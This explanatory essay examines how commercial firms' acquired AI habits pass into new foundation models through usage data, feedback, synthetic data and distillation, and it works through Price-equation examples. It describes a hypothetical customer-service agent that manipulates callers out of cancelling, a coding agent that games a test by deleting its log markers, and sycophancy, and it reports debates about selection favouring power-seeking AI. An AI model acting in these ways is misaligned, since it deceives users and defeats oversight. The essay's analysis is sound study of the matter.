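# How deployment data and commercial success feed back into the training of new foundation models

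## How foundation models are retrained and how firms build on them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used in many products. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. Other companies, called downstream firms, rent access to these models or download the ones that developers give away, and build coding tools, search assistants and call-centre agents on top. Developers release new models several times a year and train them partly on records of what happened when people used the old ones. So a habit that one firm's AI developed during use could enter the next model and, through it, the products of unrelated firms. It is uncertain how often this happens and whether the most commercially successful firms have the most influence on new models.

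### The stages of training

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. Most developers describe the process only in outline, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole sequence for six models. The training of the largest model follows the usual order.

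Pretraining comes first. The model starts with weights that encode nothing useful and repeatedly predicts the next token of a text (a token is a fragment, often about a word long). After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next more probable. This stage uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Even at this stage, models now write much of the text, and the team's software produced about 10 trillion tokens of it.

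The next stage, mid-training, continues the same exercise on longer and more carefully chosen texts, in this case about 1.9 trillion tokens. The K2 Team used it to add recordings of agents at work, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that ordinary pretraining data contains almost no such recordings. Their experiments at the chipmaker NVIDIA also suggest that later training does not simply overwrite what a model learns in mid-training. On one NVIDIA model, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on a standard test of software repair from 60.7 to 64.5, with the same fine-tuning afterwards in both cases.

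Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts take place in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or task with a way of scoring results. The K2 Team used RL to train five specialist versions of its largest model in environments such as a search engine or a simulated user. It then merged their weights into one model and finally fine-tuned that model on demonstrations.

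Developers rely on human judgement for qualities that can't be checked automatically. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that paid workers help improve its models by choosing the answers they prefer. It also writes there that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values Anthropic sets out in Claude's "constitution".

After testing, the developer releases the model. Here, "base model" means the released version, before firms adapt it. Many researchers, including Singhal and colleagues, use the term only for a model that has not yet gone through post-training.

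### What a firm adds, and where a habit can sit

Larkline, a hypothetical company, handles customer service calls for gyms, phone networks and other subscription businesses, almost entirely with AI. Over a year, its agent has learned to steer callers away from cancelling. It asks what went wrong, offers a free month, reminds callers what they would lose, and cancels only after the third request. The base model does none of this when a caller asks to cancel. The steering is an acquired trait, meaning a tendency that the base model lacked and that a firm's AI gained through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or use.

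The habit could come from several places. The most obvious is the instructions that the firm's software inserts before every conversation. Larkline has rewritten its instructions dozens of times and kept the versions after which fewer callers left. The instructions as a whole could obstruct cancellations even without a line that explicitly calls for it.

The habit can also come from the agent's tools. If Larkline's agent can grant a discount with one command but must fill in a long form to close an account, even a neutral model will close fewer accounts. The habit can also come from memory, the notes from earlier calls that the agent looks up during new ones, such as "callers who mention price usually accept a free month". If Larkline fine-tunes the model on its most successful calls, the habit becomes part of the model's weights.

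Evidence from late 2025 suggests that, for most firms, the weights are the least likely place to find acquired traits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployed agents closely. Fourteen of the 20 ran on models that the firm had not retrained. Five used supervised fine-tuning, four of them in combination with unmodified models, and one used models trained by RL. Twenty cases is a small sample, and the field changes a lot in a year, but a developer looking for a typical firm's acquired traits would still have to look mainly at the text and software around the model.

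Some firms go further and retrain the model they build on. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model on an open one called Kimi K2.5. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first pretrained the model further on code, then ran RL in a copy of its own product, with the same tools that the deployed model uses. To train in the behavior it wanted from the product, Cursor based some rewards on coding style and communication, and penalized the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Few firms retrain a model enough to count legally as developers. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains it, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

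Firms that build on the same base model inherit its behavior wherever their own instructions, tools and tuning don't change it, so they resemble one another even if none has copied another. When the developer changes the model, the change reaches every firm that runs on it, including those that had no part in causing it.

### What passes from one generation to the next

A developer who trains a new model from scratch does not reuse the old model's weights. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) contains the same declaration. This practice is common but not universal. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open 2 started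 with the compatible core of its predecessor's weights and was then trained on about 12 trillion further tokens.

However, developers keep data from one model to the next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists web material that its crawler collected from about March 2013 to May 2026, interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex (subject to users' opt-outs), and synthetic data (training material written by a model) from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources: chats and coding sessions from users who allow it or who send feedback, material from employees' use of internal models, and synthetic data from models that Anthropic never released. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a loop, in which a model writes data, developers filter them and train a model on the result, and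 that model can write the data for the next round.

Scoring rules and RL environments can also outlive a model. They are separate software that is expensive to build, and a developer can use them to train new weights with little change. Reusing them can also pass a trait on to the new model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Training for that personality had rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the creatures also became more frequent without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

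OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, though it never offered the Nerdy option. It was not fine-tuned from an earlier model, so something other than the old weights must have passed on the habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in its fine-tuning data. It has since removed the reward and filtered the data for later training, and for GPT-5.5 it added an instruction in Codex against mentioning such creatures. The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction. The habit began in OpenAI's own training, not with a customer, and the company did not measure how much the reward and the data each contributed.

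Outsiders can rarely trace whether deployment data went into a new model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 openly available models or model groups against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored higher overall than Llama 2 but lost credit on the criterion most relevant here, disclosure of whether the developer had trained on usage data. A lower score shows that the developer documented less, but not whether it did anything differently.

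Besides training a successor, a developer can update a model that is already on the market, and the two have different consequences. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run and treat whatever the developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model. A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is new or an update. "GPT-5.5" sounds like a revision of GPT-5, but OpenAI declares it a separate model.

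If Larkline's developer includes Larkline's calls in another round of post-training for its current model, the training adds the steering to the existing weights, and other firms get it with the update. The calls would take longer to influence the successor model, and they might not influence it at all. The developer has to keep the calls, select them and leave them in after filtering, and their effect has to last through every later stage of training. If the successor is trained from scratch, anything not included in its training again is lost. Larkline can still steer its own agent from the first day by giving the new model its old instructions.

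### Four channels, seen from one company

Larkline's habit has four possible ways into a new base model, and a single phone call can feed more than one of them.

**Usage data**, also called deployment data, is the record of a model at work: prompts, outputs, tool calls, edits, and what the user did next. Larkline's would be call transcripts, if its contract lets the developer train on them. The effect depends on which half of a transcript the developer uses. If the new model learns to reproduce the agent's side, it also learns the steering. If the developer also removes Larkline's instructions beforehand, the new model learns to steer without being told to, so a behavior that came from the firm's prompt becomes part of the model's weights. A developer might instead keep only the callers' side, say to build a simulated angry subscriber for an RL environment. The new model would then train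 on the same situation without learning the steering, unless the scoring rewards getting the subscriber to stay.

**Preference feedback.** Users show their preferences through ratings or through behaviour, such as keeping an edit, coming back or buying. Here Larkline would supply scores for its calls, and the developer would not need the agent's wording. If calls that end with the subscription intact score higher, a model trained on those scores may learn on its own to steer callers away from cancelling. The effect depends on whose approval the developer records. A caller who gives up and hangs up counts as a success in Larkline's retention figures, but the same caller's one-star rating would train the model against steering.

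**Synthetic data.** A developer might have a model write a hundred thousand sample service calls. An unmodified base model doesn't have the steering habit of Larkline's agent, so its samples will mostly reflect its own habits. The steering gets into the samples only if the developer gives the model some of Larkline's calls as examples, uses Larkline's agent to write the samples, or uses a model that picked up the steering in an earlier update. It then appears in invented conversations between fictional callers and companies, which makes it hard to trace back to Larkline.

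In **distillation**, a developer trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, by training it on the teacher's outputs. This overlaps with training on synthetic data, since the teacher's outputs are also model-written text, and differs mainly in aiming to copy a particular model. Developers do this with their own models; the K2 Team used several teachers to finish its smallest one. It can also happen between companies. A rival that wanted to match Larkline's retention figures could, without Larkline's agreement or knowledge, send the agent thousands of made-up complaints and train a model on the replies. Those replies would reflect the steering, even though the rival would never see the instructions behind it.

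## What it would mean for a base model to inherit from successful firms

Larkline's habit could enter a new base model even if Larkline were going bankrupt, because a failing company also leaves transcripts behind. The idea that base models inherit from successful firms in particular is a stronger one, and it rests on five premises:

1. Firms' AIs acquire traits that the base model lacks or shows less often.
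2. Some of these traits help the firms that have them to thrive.
3. Thriving firms supply more of the material that developers train on.
4. The next base model takes up some of the traits in that material.
5. Every firm that builds on the next model receives them.

Firms could pass traits to the base model even if their success did not affect how much influence they had. A firm's influence would then depend on how much usable data it produced.

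The role of success is easy to overestimate. Larkline may have grown because it charged less than its rivals, while the steering didn't help or even lost it clients. Larkline's data would still contain the habit. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean more data. A firm that handles a few hundred expensive legal cases a year can earn more than a free homework app with a million users but produce far fewer records. A large customer whose contract rules out training supplies no training data.

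Experiments are needed to determine how much the next model inherits from successful firms. Whatever it inherits will almost certainly reach all firms, since they all run on the same model.

### How habits spread from firm to firm

Successful firms' habits can also spread without a shared model. A Larkline manager might leave to found a competitor and take the agent's instructions along, or a rival might study Larkline's calls and write similar instructions. Firms with profitable habits grow and attract imitators while other firms close, so those habits become common. A line of firms connected by this kind of copying is a firm lineage. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) describes firms as vehicles for habits and for routines, which are a firm's regular ways of doing things.

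In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed three conditions for a process to count as natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must affect how well members survive and reproduce (differences in fitness). In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich apply these conditions to AI. The conditions don't mention genes, and Boudry and Friederich argue that many markets meet them, because products differ, descend from earlier products, and continue or disappear according to what customers buy.

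Firm lineages can meet the conditions too. Larkline and its rivals handle cancellations differently, the difference affects their growth, and the firm founded by Larkline's former manager resembles Larkline more than it resembles the others.

The base-model route breaks the link between parent and offspring because the developer mixes everyone's data and returns one model to everyone. After the update, Larkline, its closest rival and a clinic's booking service all start from the same weights, so how much steering a firm inherits through those weights doesn't depend on how much its own AI steered before. Firms therefore still differ only in what each adds to the model, and natural selection among them can act only on those differences.

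Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, according to Boudry and Friederich's summary of his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, members of a population copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, and some of their parts specialise in reproduction. Small changes in their make-up usually have small effects on fitness, and their success depends more on their own features than on chance. Boudry and Friederich add that in clear cases each member inherits from only a few parents, so the family tree has distinct branches.

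By these standards, firm lineages lie somewhere in the middle. A new firm can copy an agent's instructions exactly, which isn't possible with the working habits of human staff. But firms also borrow from unrelated competitors, and luck plays a large part in which firms survive. A base model trained on pooled data is much further from the clear cases, because it can have thousands of parents, it passes traits to firms that contributed no data, and its developer can redesign it between releases.

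The Darwinian description may fit better one level up, among competing developers' models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as what evolves, and fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training as reproduction. It classes weight changes within a single training run as development, closer to an animal's growth than to evolution. On this view, Larkline's calls are part of one model's development, and selection happens afterwards, if that model does better or worse than other developers' models.

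### The Price equation and a worked example

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait level, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is its offspring's average trait level minus its own. W is the average number of offspring per parent, and ΔZ is the change in the population's average trait level from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. E is the average over all parents.

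The first term measures selection, and the second measures change between parents and offspring from any cause, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any population but can't by itself show what caused a change. If every new firm copied its parent exactly, the second term would be zero, and only selection could make a habit more common.

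For a base model, firms take the place of parents. Let w be a firm's share of the usable training data divided by the average share, which makes W equal to 1. Every firm starts at the base model's level of the trait, b, and its own AI ends up at some level a. Because all firms start at the same level, they have no inherited differences for selection to act on, and the first term is zero. The entire gap between the base model and the pooled data falls into the second term, which splits again:

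gap = (A − b) + Cov(w, a)

A is the average of the firms' levels, with every firm counted equally, so A − b is the acquired change, or how far the firms' AIs moved on average from the base model. The covariance is the extra amount that arises because firms with more of the trait supply more data. It measures selection only if commercial success determines the firms' shares of the data.

The next model closes just a fraction of this gap. With t for that fraction, the transmission, the next model's level is:

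b′ = b + t × [(A − b) + Cov(w, a)]

A hypothetical base model ends 5% of its replies with an offer to do another task. Three firms build on it, and the more successful a firm is, the more usable data it supplies.

| Firm | Replies that end with an offer | Share of usable data | Relative weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-form helper | 5% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Travel agent | 10% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Shopping assistant | 30% | 50% | 1.5 |

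In the pooled data, 19% of replies end with an offer (0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 30), compared with a plain average of 15% across the three firms. The pooled rate is 14 percentage points above the base model's, with 10 points from acquired change and 4 from selection. The covariance formula also gives 4 points for selection. With the weights scaled to average 1, multiplying each firm's distance from the average weight by its distance from the average trait level gives 4, 0.5 and 7.5, which average 4.

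If transmission is 10%, the next base model makes such offers in 6.4% of its replies. If the three firms had supplied equal amounts of data, it would make them in 6%. Most of the rise comes from firms changing the habit in the same direction, and success adds less.

The habit can spread even when selection works against it. Suppose the tax-form helper supplies 50% of the data and the shopping assistant 20%. Selection is now −3.5 points and the pooled level is 11.5%, but the habit's rate in the next model still rises to 5.65%. Finding a firm's habit in a new base model is therefore no evidence that the habit spread because the firm succeeded. To determine whether it did, one would need to know how common the habit was at each firm and how much data each firm supplied.

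Suppose the developer has to exclude the shopping assistant's data. The other two firms then supply 40% and 60% of the data, the pooled level is 8%, and the next model is at 5.3%. Excluding one firm removes almost four-fifths of the rise. Even a very successful firm has no influence through this channel unless the developer is allowed to train on its data.

The clinic's booking service, which supplied no data, also moves from 5% to 6.4% when it adopts the new model. If the three firms instead left copies of themselves in the proportions 20, 30 and 50, their descendants would average 19%, but the clinic would stay at 5%. In this example, pooling changes each firm less but affects all of them.

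In the example, every firm's habits transmit equally well. In practice, a developer might train more on one firm's coding sessions than on another's phone calls, and later post-training might erase some habits but not others. Transmission could exceed 100% if training amplifies a habit, or fall below zero if the developer uses the data as examples of what to avoid. The result after many generations also depends on how quickly firms' AIs learn new habits and how far pooling dilutes them.

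### Whether this is Lamarckian inheritance

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held in the early nineteenth century that animals pass on changes they acquire during their lives. In the usual example, a blacksmith's children inherit the strong arms he developed at the forge. Biologists rejected this as a general account of heredity. In most animals, the cells that produce eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, and exercise doesn't encode stronger muscles in the genes those cells carry.

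Several researchers now apply the term "Lamarckian" to AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" for selection among existing models or agents and "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Paul Rainey, a biologist who studies microbial evolution, describes current language models as cases of "persistence without descent", in which developers keep retraining the system and retain its improvements, but the system has no offspring. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance and considers it non-Darwinian.

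Economists had already argued over whether the word "Lamarckian" fits firms. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called their theory Lamarckian in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), because firms change their routines when they run into trouble and can pass the changed routines on. In 2011, the economist Pavel Pelikan remarked that most evolutionary economists seemed to accept this view at least in part, as Hodgson quotes in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*.

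Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) reject the label "Lamarckian" in *Dismantling Lamarckism*. They argue that one must first identify what corresponds to the genotype (the inherited information) and the phenotype (the body and behaviour that develop from it). Inheritance is Lamarckian only if something the phenotype acquires gets encoded in a genotype that passes to the next generation. They argue that socio-economic evolution does not readily fit this description, even though routines can adapt within an organisation. Hodgson later denied that this ruled out any influence of a firm's experience on its routines. He and Knudsen accept such an influence but consider "Lamarckian" a misleading name for it.

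Larkline illustrates the difficulty. If it rewrites its agent's instructions and a rival copies them, the rival receives the rewritten instructions, much as offspring receive a mutated gene. The agent's behaviour doesn't have to alter the instructions for the change to be inherited.

Training on Larkline's calls comes closer to the strict definition. If the base model's weights are the genotype and the behaviour of Larkline's agent is the phenotype, the steering starts outside the weights and enters the next model's weights through the calls. The fit isn't perfect, because a developer who trains from scratch carries over data but no weights, so the training data could also be called the genotype. And if Larkline had fine-tuned its own copy of the model, the steering would already be in a set of weights before the next model inherited anything.

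How a trait is passed on matters more than the word we use for it. A firm that copies Larkline's instructions can read them and delete the parts it dislikes, but a firm that gets the steering through a new base model receives no such text and may not know that the habit came from another company's business.

The Lamarckian label can also mislead if readers take it to mean that inherited traits are improvements. Steering raised Larkline's retention figures, but it would be a defect in the clinic's booking service, where patients need to cancel appointments quickly. Training on the calls could pass on steering whether it is an improvement or a defect.

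Selection still matters when inheritance is Lamarckian. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argue in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* that even if organisms inherited acquired traits, a full explanation would still need variation, selection and inheritance. In the worked example, learning by the firms' AIs explains why the shopping assistant makes so many offers, but selection is needed to explain why that firm's replies make up half of the training data.

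### Breeding or natural selection?

Developers decide which data to collect, what to filter out, which behaviour to reward and which model to release. This looks more like dog breeding than natural selection, as Boudry and Friederich argue about AI development as a whole. They were responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between companies subjects AIs to natural selection and will favour selfish, power-seeking ones.

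Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and that it has produced many gentle and obedient breeds because breeders wanted them. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI models were domesticated in this sense when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They don't equate "domesticated" with "safe", because people have also bred dogs to fight.

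None of the five premises requires selection to be blind, so the objection does not refute any of them. The arithmetic of the Price equation is the same whether a firm's weight reflects its customers' choices, the developer's filter or both.

The objection changes which traits we should expect to be passed on. A developer who notices a trait and dislikes it can select against it, but the result depends on how reliably the developer can recognise it. Suppose the developer of the invented model finds the closing offers annoying and removes nine out of ten replies that contain one. The share of replies with offers in the pooled data falls from 19% to about 2.3%, less than the base model's own 5%. With 10% transmission, the next model makes offers in about 4.7% of its replies, fewer than its predecessor. If the filter catches only half of them, about 10.5% of the remaining replies contain offers,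 and the next model's rate rises to about 5.5%.

A developer can also favour a trait by accident. Suppose the three firms supply equal amounts of raw data, and the developer prefers long conversations because they contain more multi-step work. Its filter keeps 40% of the tax-form helper's replies, 60% of the travel agent's and all of the shopping assistant's. The firms' shares of the kept data are again 20%, 30% and 50%, and the pooled level is again 4 points above the plain average. Offers to do another task make conversations longer, so a filter for length favours them. The extra 4 points here have nothing to do with commercial success.

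Breeders of plants and animals have had the same problem. Boudry and Friederich mention crops, including varieties of potato, that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They also recall Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, where breeders aim at a particular result, and unconscious selection, where people change a breed simply by favouring certain animals. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) cites Google's image generator, which produced ethnically diverse Vikings and American founding fathers, as a sign of how strongly AI companies select for inoffensive products. Those images were still a side effect, and they exposed Google to ridicule.

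A debate in 2026 was about how much control breeders have. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. They also object to Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication, in passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One objection is that selection happens at several stages. Even if developers select for docility, the platforms that build on their models may select for engagement, virality or evading filters, and so bring unwanted traits back.

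Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties came from the separate decisions of thousands of farmers, and people bred dogs in many different directions. He concludes that having a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type.

This reply works for breeds that stay apart, as they do when each firm keeps its own instructions and tuning. Sharing a base model is more like all the breeders crossing their dogs every year and taking home puppies from the same litter. Opposite preferences then tend to cancel out, while a preference that most firms share can accumulate, as the wish for customers to come back might. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, likens satisfied customers' purchases to a model's reproduction and predicts that they will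 favour usefulness but also sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Boudry also argues that a trait selected for engagement still derives from human intentions, as addictive cigarettes derive from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit. That fairly describes the firm that bred the trait. But a clinic that later gets the trait with its base model didn't intend it, and perhaps the developer didn't either.

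The two sides disagree more sharply about traits that might accompany intelligence. Müller and his co-authors argue that farmers bred animals for features that don't affect whether humans stay in control, such as fur colour or milk, whereas developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which does affect it. Boudry answers that chess computers far outplay every human and have become no harder to control. But chess programs are a weak test, because Boudry and Friederich themselves describe such a program as having a narrow goal and no conception of itself or its effects on the world, and they expect developers to build systems that do have such a conception.

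The two sides are closer on unintended selection. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

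A developer only has to overlook a trait for it to pass from firms to a base model. A habit that appears in every fifth reply is easy to find in testing, but Larkline's steering appears only when someone tries to cancel a subscription, and a test suite without that situation would miss it. Boudry expects AI companies to retrain their models when unwanted behaviour appears, but they can do so only after someone notices. The next model was already in training when OpenAI withdrew the personality behind its models' goblins.

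Breeding and selection by success can also operate together. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to govern by without measurable thresholds. The Price equation is one possible way to measure the two effects in pooled training data. Suppose the three firms supply 30%, 30% and 40% of the raw data, and the developer's filter changes the shares to 20%, 30% and 50%. Before filtering, the pooled level is 16.5%, which is 1.5 points above the plain average. The filter adds another 2.5 points, for a total increase of 4. At most 1.5 of those points can come from the firms' success, and the rest come from the developer's choices. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't make this calculation, because it requires each firm's share before and after filtering.

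## Mathematical models of learning and pooling across generations

The Price equation describes a single step from one generation to the next. We need a rule for repeating that step to see where a habit ends up after many model releases. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, gives such a rule, with proofs about how quickly different kinds of evolution adjust to a changed environment.

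### How fast inherited learning works

Lo and Zhao model a large population whose members choose between two actions, a and b. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone. Action a succeeds in one state and b in the other. Members who chose the successful action have offspring, and the rest have none. If everyone always chose the action more likely to succeed, the population would die out the first time that action failed. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run therefore splits its choices according to the odds, so if a succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of its members choose a. Any other split slows growth. Near the optimum, this loss rises with the square of the error in the split, so halving the error removes about three-quarters of the loss.

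Then the odds change, and action a succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%. Almost everyone still follows the old split, but in the simulations one member in 10,000 already follows the new one.

In the Darwinian case, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population improves only because that rare member's descendants multiply faster. In the Lamarckian case, members also learn during their lives and pass on some of what they learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, written λ (lambda):

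new behaviour = old behaviour + λ × (target − old behaviour)

The fraction λ is how much a member learns multiplied by how much of that learning passes to its offspring. If a firm's AI covers 60% of the distance to a target and half of that change reaches the next model, λ is 0.3.

With λ at 0.3, the share of members choosing a rises from 40% to 46% in the first generation, then to 50.2%, 53.1%, 55.2% and 56.6%. The increase shrinks from 6 points in the first generation to 1.4 in the fifth because each generation closes 30% of the remaining gap. After five generations, about 17% (0.7⁵) of the original gap remains.

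The third case, agent-directed evolution, adds a search before the learning. An agent produces several variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, and an outside evaluator picks the best. In simulations with λ at 0.1, cutting the lost growth to 1% of its initial level took about 145 generations in the Darwinian case, 22 in the Lamarckian case and 6.2 in the agent-directed case with one variant per generation. With ten variants, it still took 3.9 generations, because no variant could close more than half of the gap.

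Most of the delay in the Darwinian population comes from the time a rare lineage takes to become common. Learning doesn't require such a lineage to exist, but it is faster in the long run only if λ is large enough. For the change from 40% to 60%, the threshold is about 0.078, so selection alone would be faster with λ at 0.05.

Simulations can also exaggerate the benefit of inherited learning by comparing it with a weak alternative. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) simulated creatures that harvest food, rest and divide on a grid, and that pass learned preferences to their offspring. The population filled the grid in all 20 runs with inherited learning, but in only two or none, depending on the method, when random changes of the same size replaced the learned ones. About a quarter of that random change (by squared size) fell on situations the creatures could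 never meet. When Wu and colleagues confined the random changes to situations in which the parent had learned something, the population filled the grid in 18 of 20 runs, though it took about three times as long as with real learning.

For base models, the transmission fraction from the worked example plays much the same role as λ. The main difference is that Lo and Zhao hold the target fixed. In the worked example, 5% of the base model's replies ended with an offer to do another task, the rate in the pooled data was 19%, and transmission was 10%. If the firms want the same levels whatever model they start from, the base model approaches 19% and reaches about 14% after ten generations. If their AIs instead always end up 14 points above the base model, the base model gains 1.4 points each generation, so it reaches 19% after ten generations and keeps rising.

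A single λ may not be enough to describe how a trait passes from one generation of models to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through three lines of language models. The first model in each line trained on text about owls, and its successors trained on numbers. Between the first and tenth generations after that model, the share of answers showing the trait fell from 55.6% to 21.1%, an average loss of about 10% per generation. A probe's reading of the trait in the models' internal activity fell more slowly and was still about half of the teacher's level at the end. A λ estimated from the answers would therefore differ from one estimated from internal activity.

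Other assumptions of the λ model fail in real training. Lo and Zhao reduce behaviour to one number, keep λ constant and assume every attempt moves that number in the right direction. In practice, developers change their data and methods with every release, and a round of training can move a trait in the wrong direction.

### When the target is wrong

Suppose the evaluator aims for 70% when 60% is best. Lo and Zhao prove that the agent then approaches 70% as quickly as it would have approached 60%. Its measured performance keeps improving, but the true loss never disappears, and adding variants only gets the agent to 70% sooner. They give the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, as a real example. One descendant earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the log markers that the test relied on.

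In the model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage because a lineage with the right behaviour survives and grows faster, but this can be very slow. If the best share is 60% and the evaluator's target is 70%, the better lineage gains about 2.3% on the other each generation. Starting from one member in 10,000, it would take roughly 400 generations to reach half the population.

A developer who scores Larkline's calls by whether the subscriber stays has set a wrong target of this kind, and each release will get better at hitting it. The correction would have to come from a competitor whose agent cancels when asked and wins customers that way. But a competitor that uses the same base model also inherits the steering, and has to notice and remove it. This suggests that sharing a base model weakens the correction, which depends on some lineage having kept the right behaviour. Lo and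 Zhao don't model firms that share a base model.

### What pooling does to a rare trait

In the λ model, each lineage inherits only from its own ancestors, while a base model can draw on the records of thousands of firms. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses population genetics, the mathematics of how gene variants spread or vanish, to work out the effects of inheriting from several parents.

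He represents a model as a list of items, each with a probability. An item can be a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. A child model trains on a finite sample of its parent's output, so rare items can drop out by chance, just as rare gene variants do in a small population. This is the mechanism behind model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on model output. If a child trains on an even mix of several parents' outputs, each item's probability in the mix is the average of its probabilities in the parents.

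In blending inheritance, a theory of heredity from before Mendel, offspring were likewise an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin used this theory to argue against Darwin. A rare animal with a useful new feature would almost certainly mate with an ordinary one, so its offspring would have half of the feature, their offspring a quarter, and within a few generations too little of it would remain for selection to act on. Mendel's work answered the objection by showing that genes pass on whole or not at all, so a rare variant can stay at full strength in the few individuals that carry it.

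Pooling data from several firms amounts to blending inheritance with more than two parents. Suppose 20 firms supply equal amounts of data, and one firm's AI always shows a habit that the others never show. A model that exactly reproduces the pool shows the habit 5% of the time. If each cross halved the habit, as in Jenkin's argument, it would take more than four crosses to dilute it that far.

Adding parents doesn't protect a very rare item either. The item is 20 times more likely to appear in a mix of 20 parents than in one parent picked at random, but its share of the mix is 20 times smaller, and Gilestro proves that the two effects cancel. For more common items, training on the mix is safer than training on one parent.

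A diluted habit can still come back. Gilestro notes that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if the same variant keeps arising, and a firm can keep reintroducing a habit. Suppose the one firm restores its habit to full strength on every new base model, while the other 19 leave it at the level they receive. The habit's level is then 9.75% in the second pool, or (100 + 19 × 5) / 20, 14.3% in the third and 40% in the tenth. This follows the λ rule, with λ equal to the firm's 5% share of the data. If each new model also takes up only a tenth of the difference, λ is 0.005, and the habit is still at about 5% after ten generations. If one of the other 19 firms removes the habit from every new base model, the habit's level in the pool can never exceed 50%.

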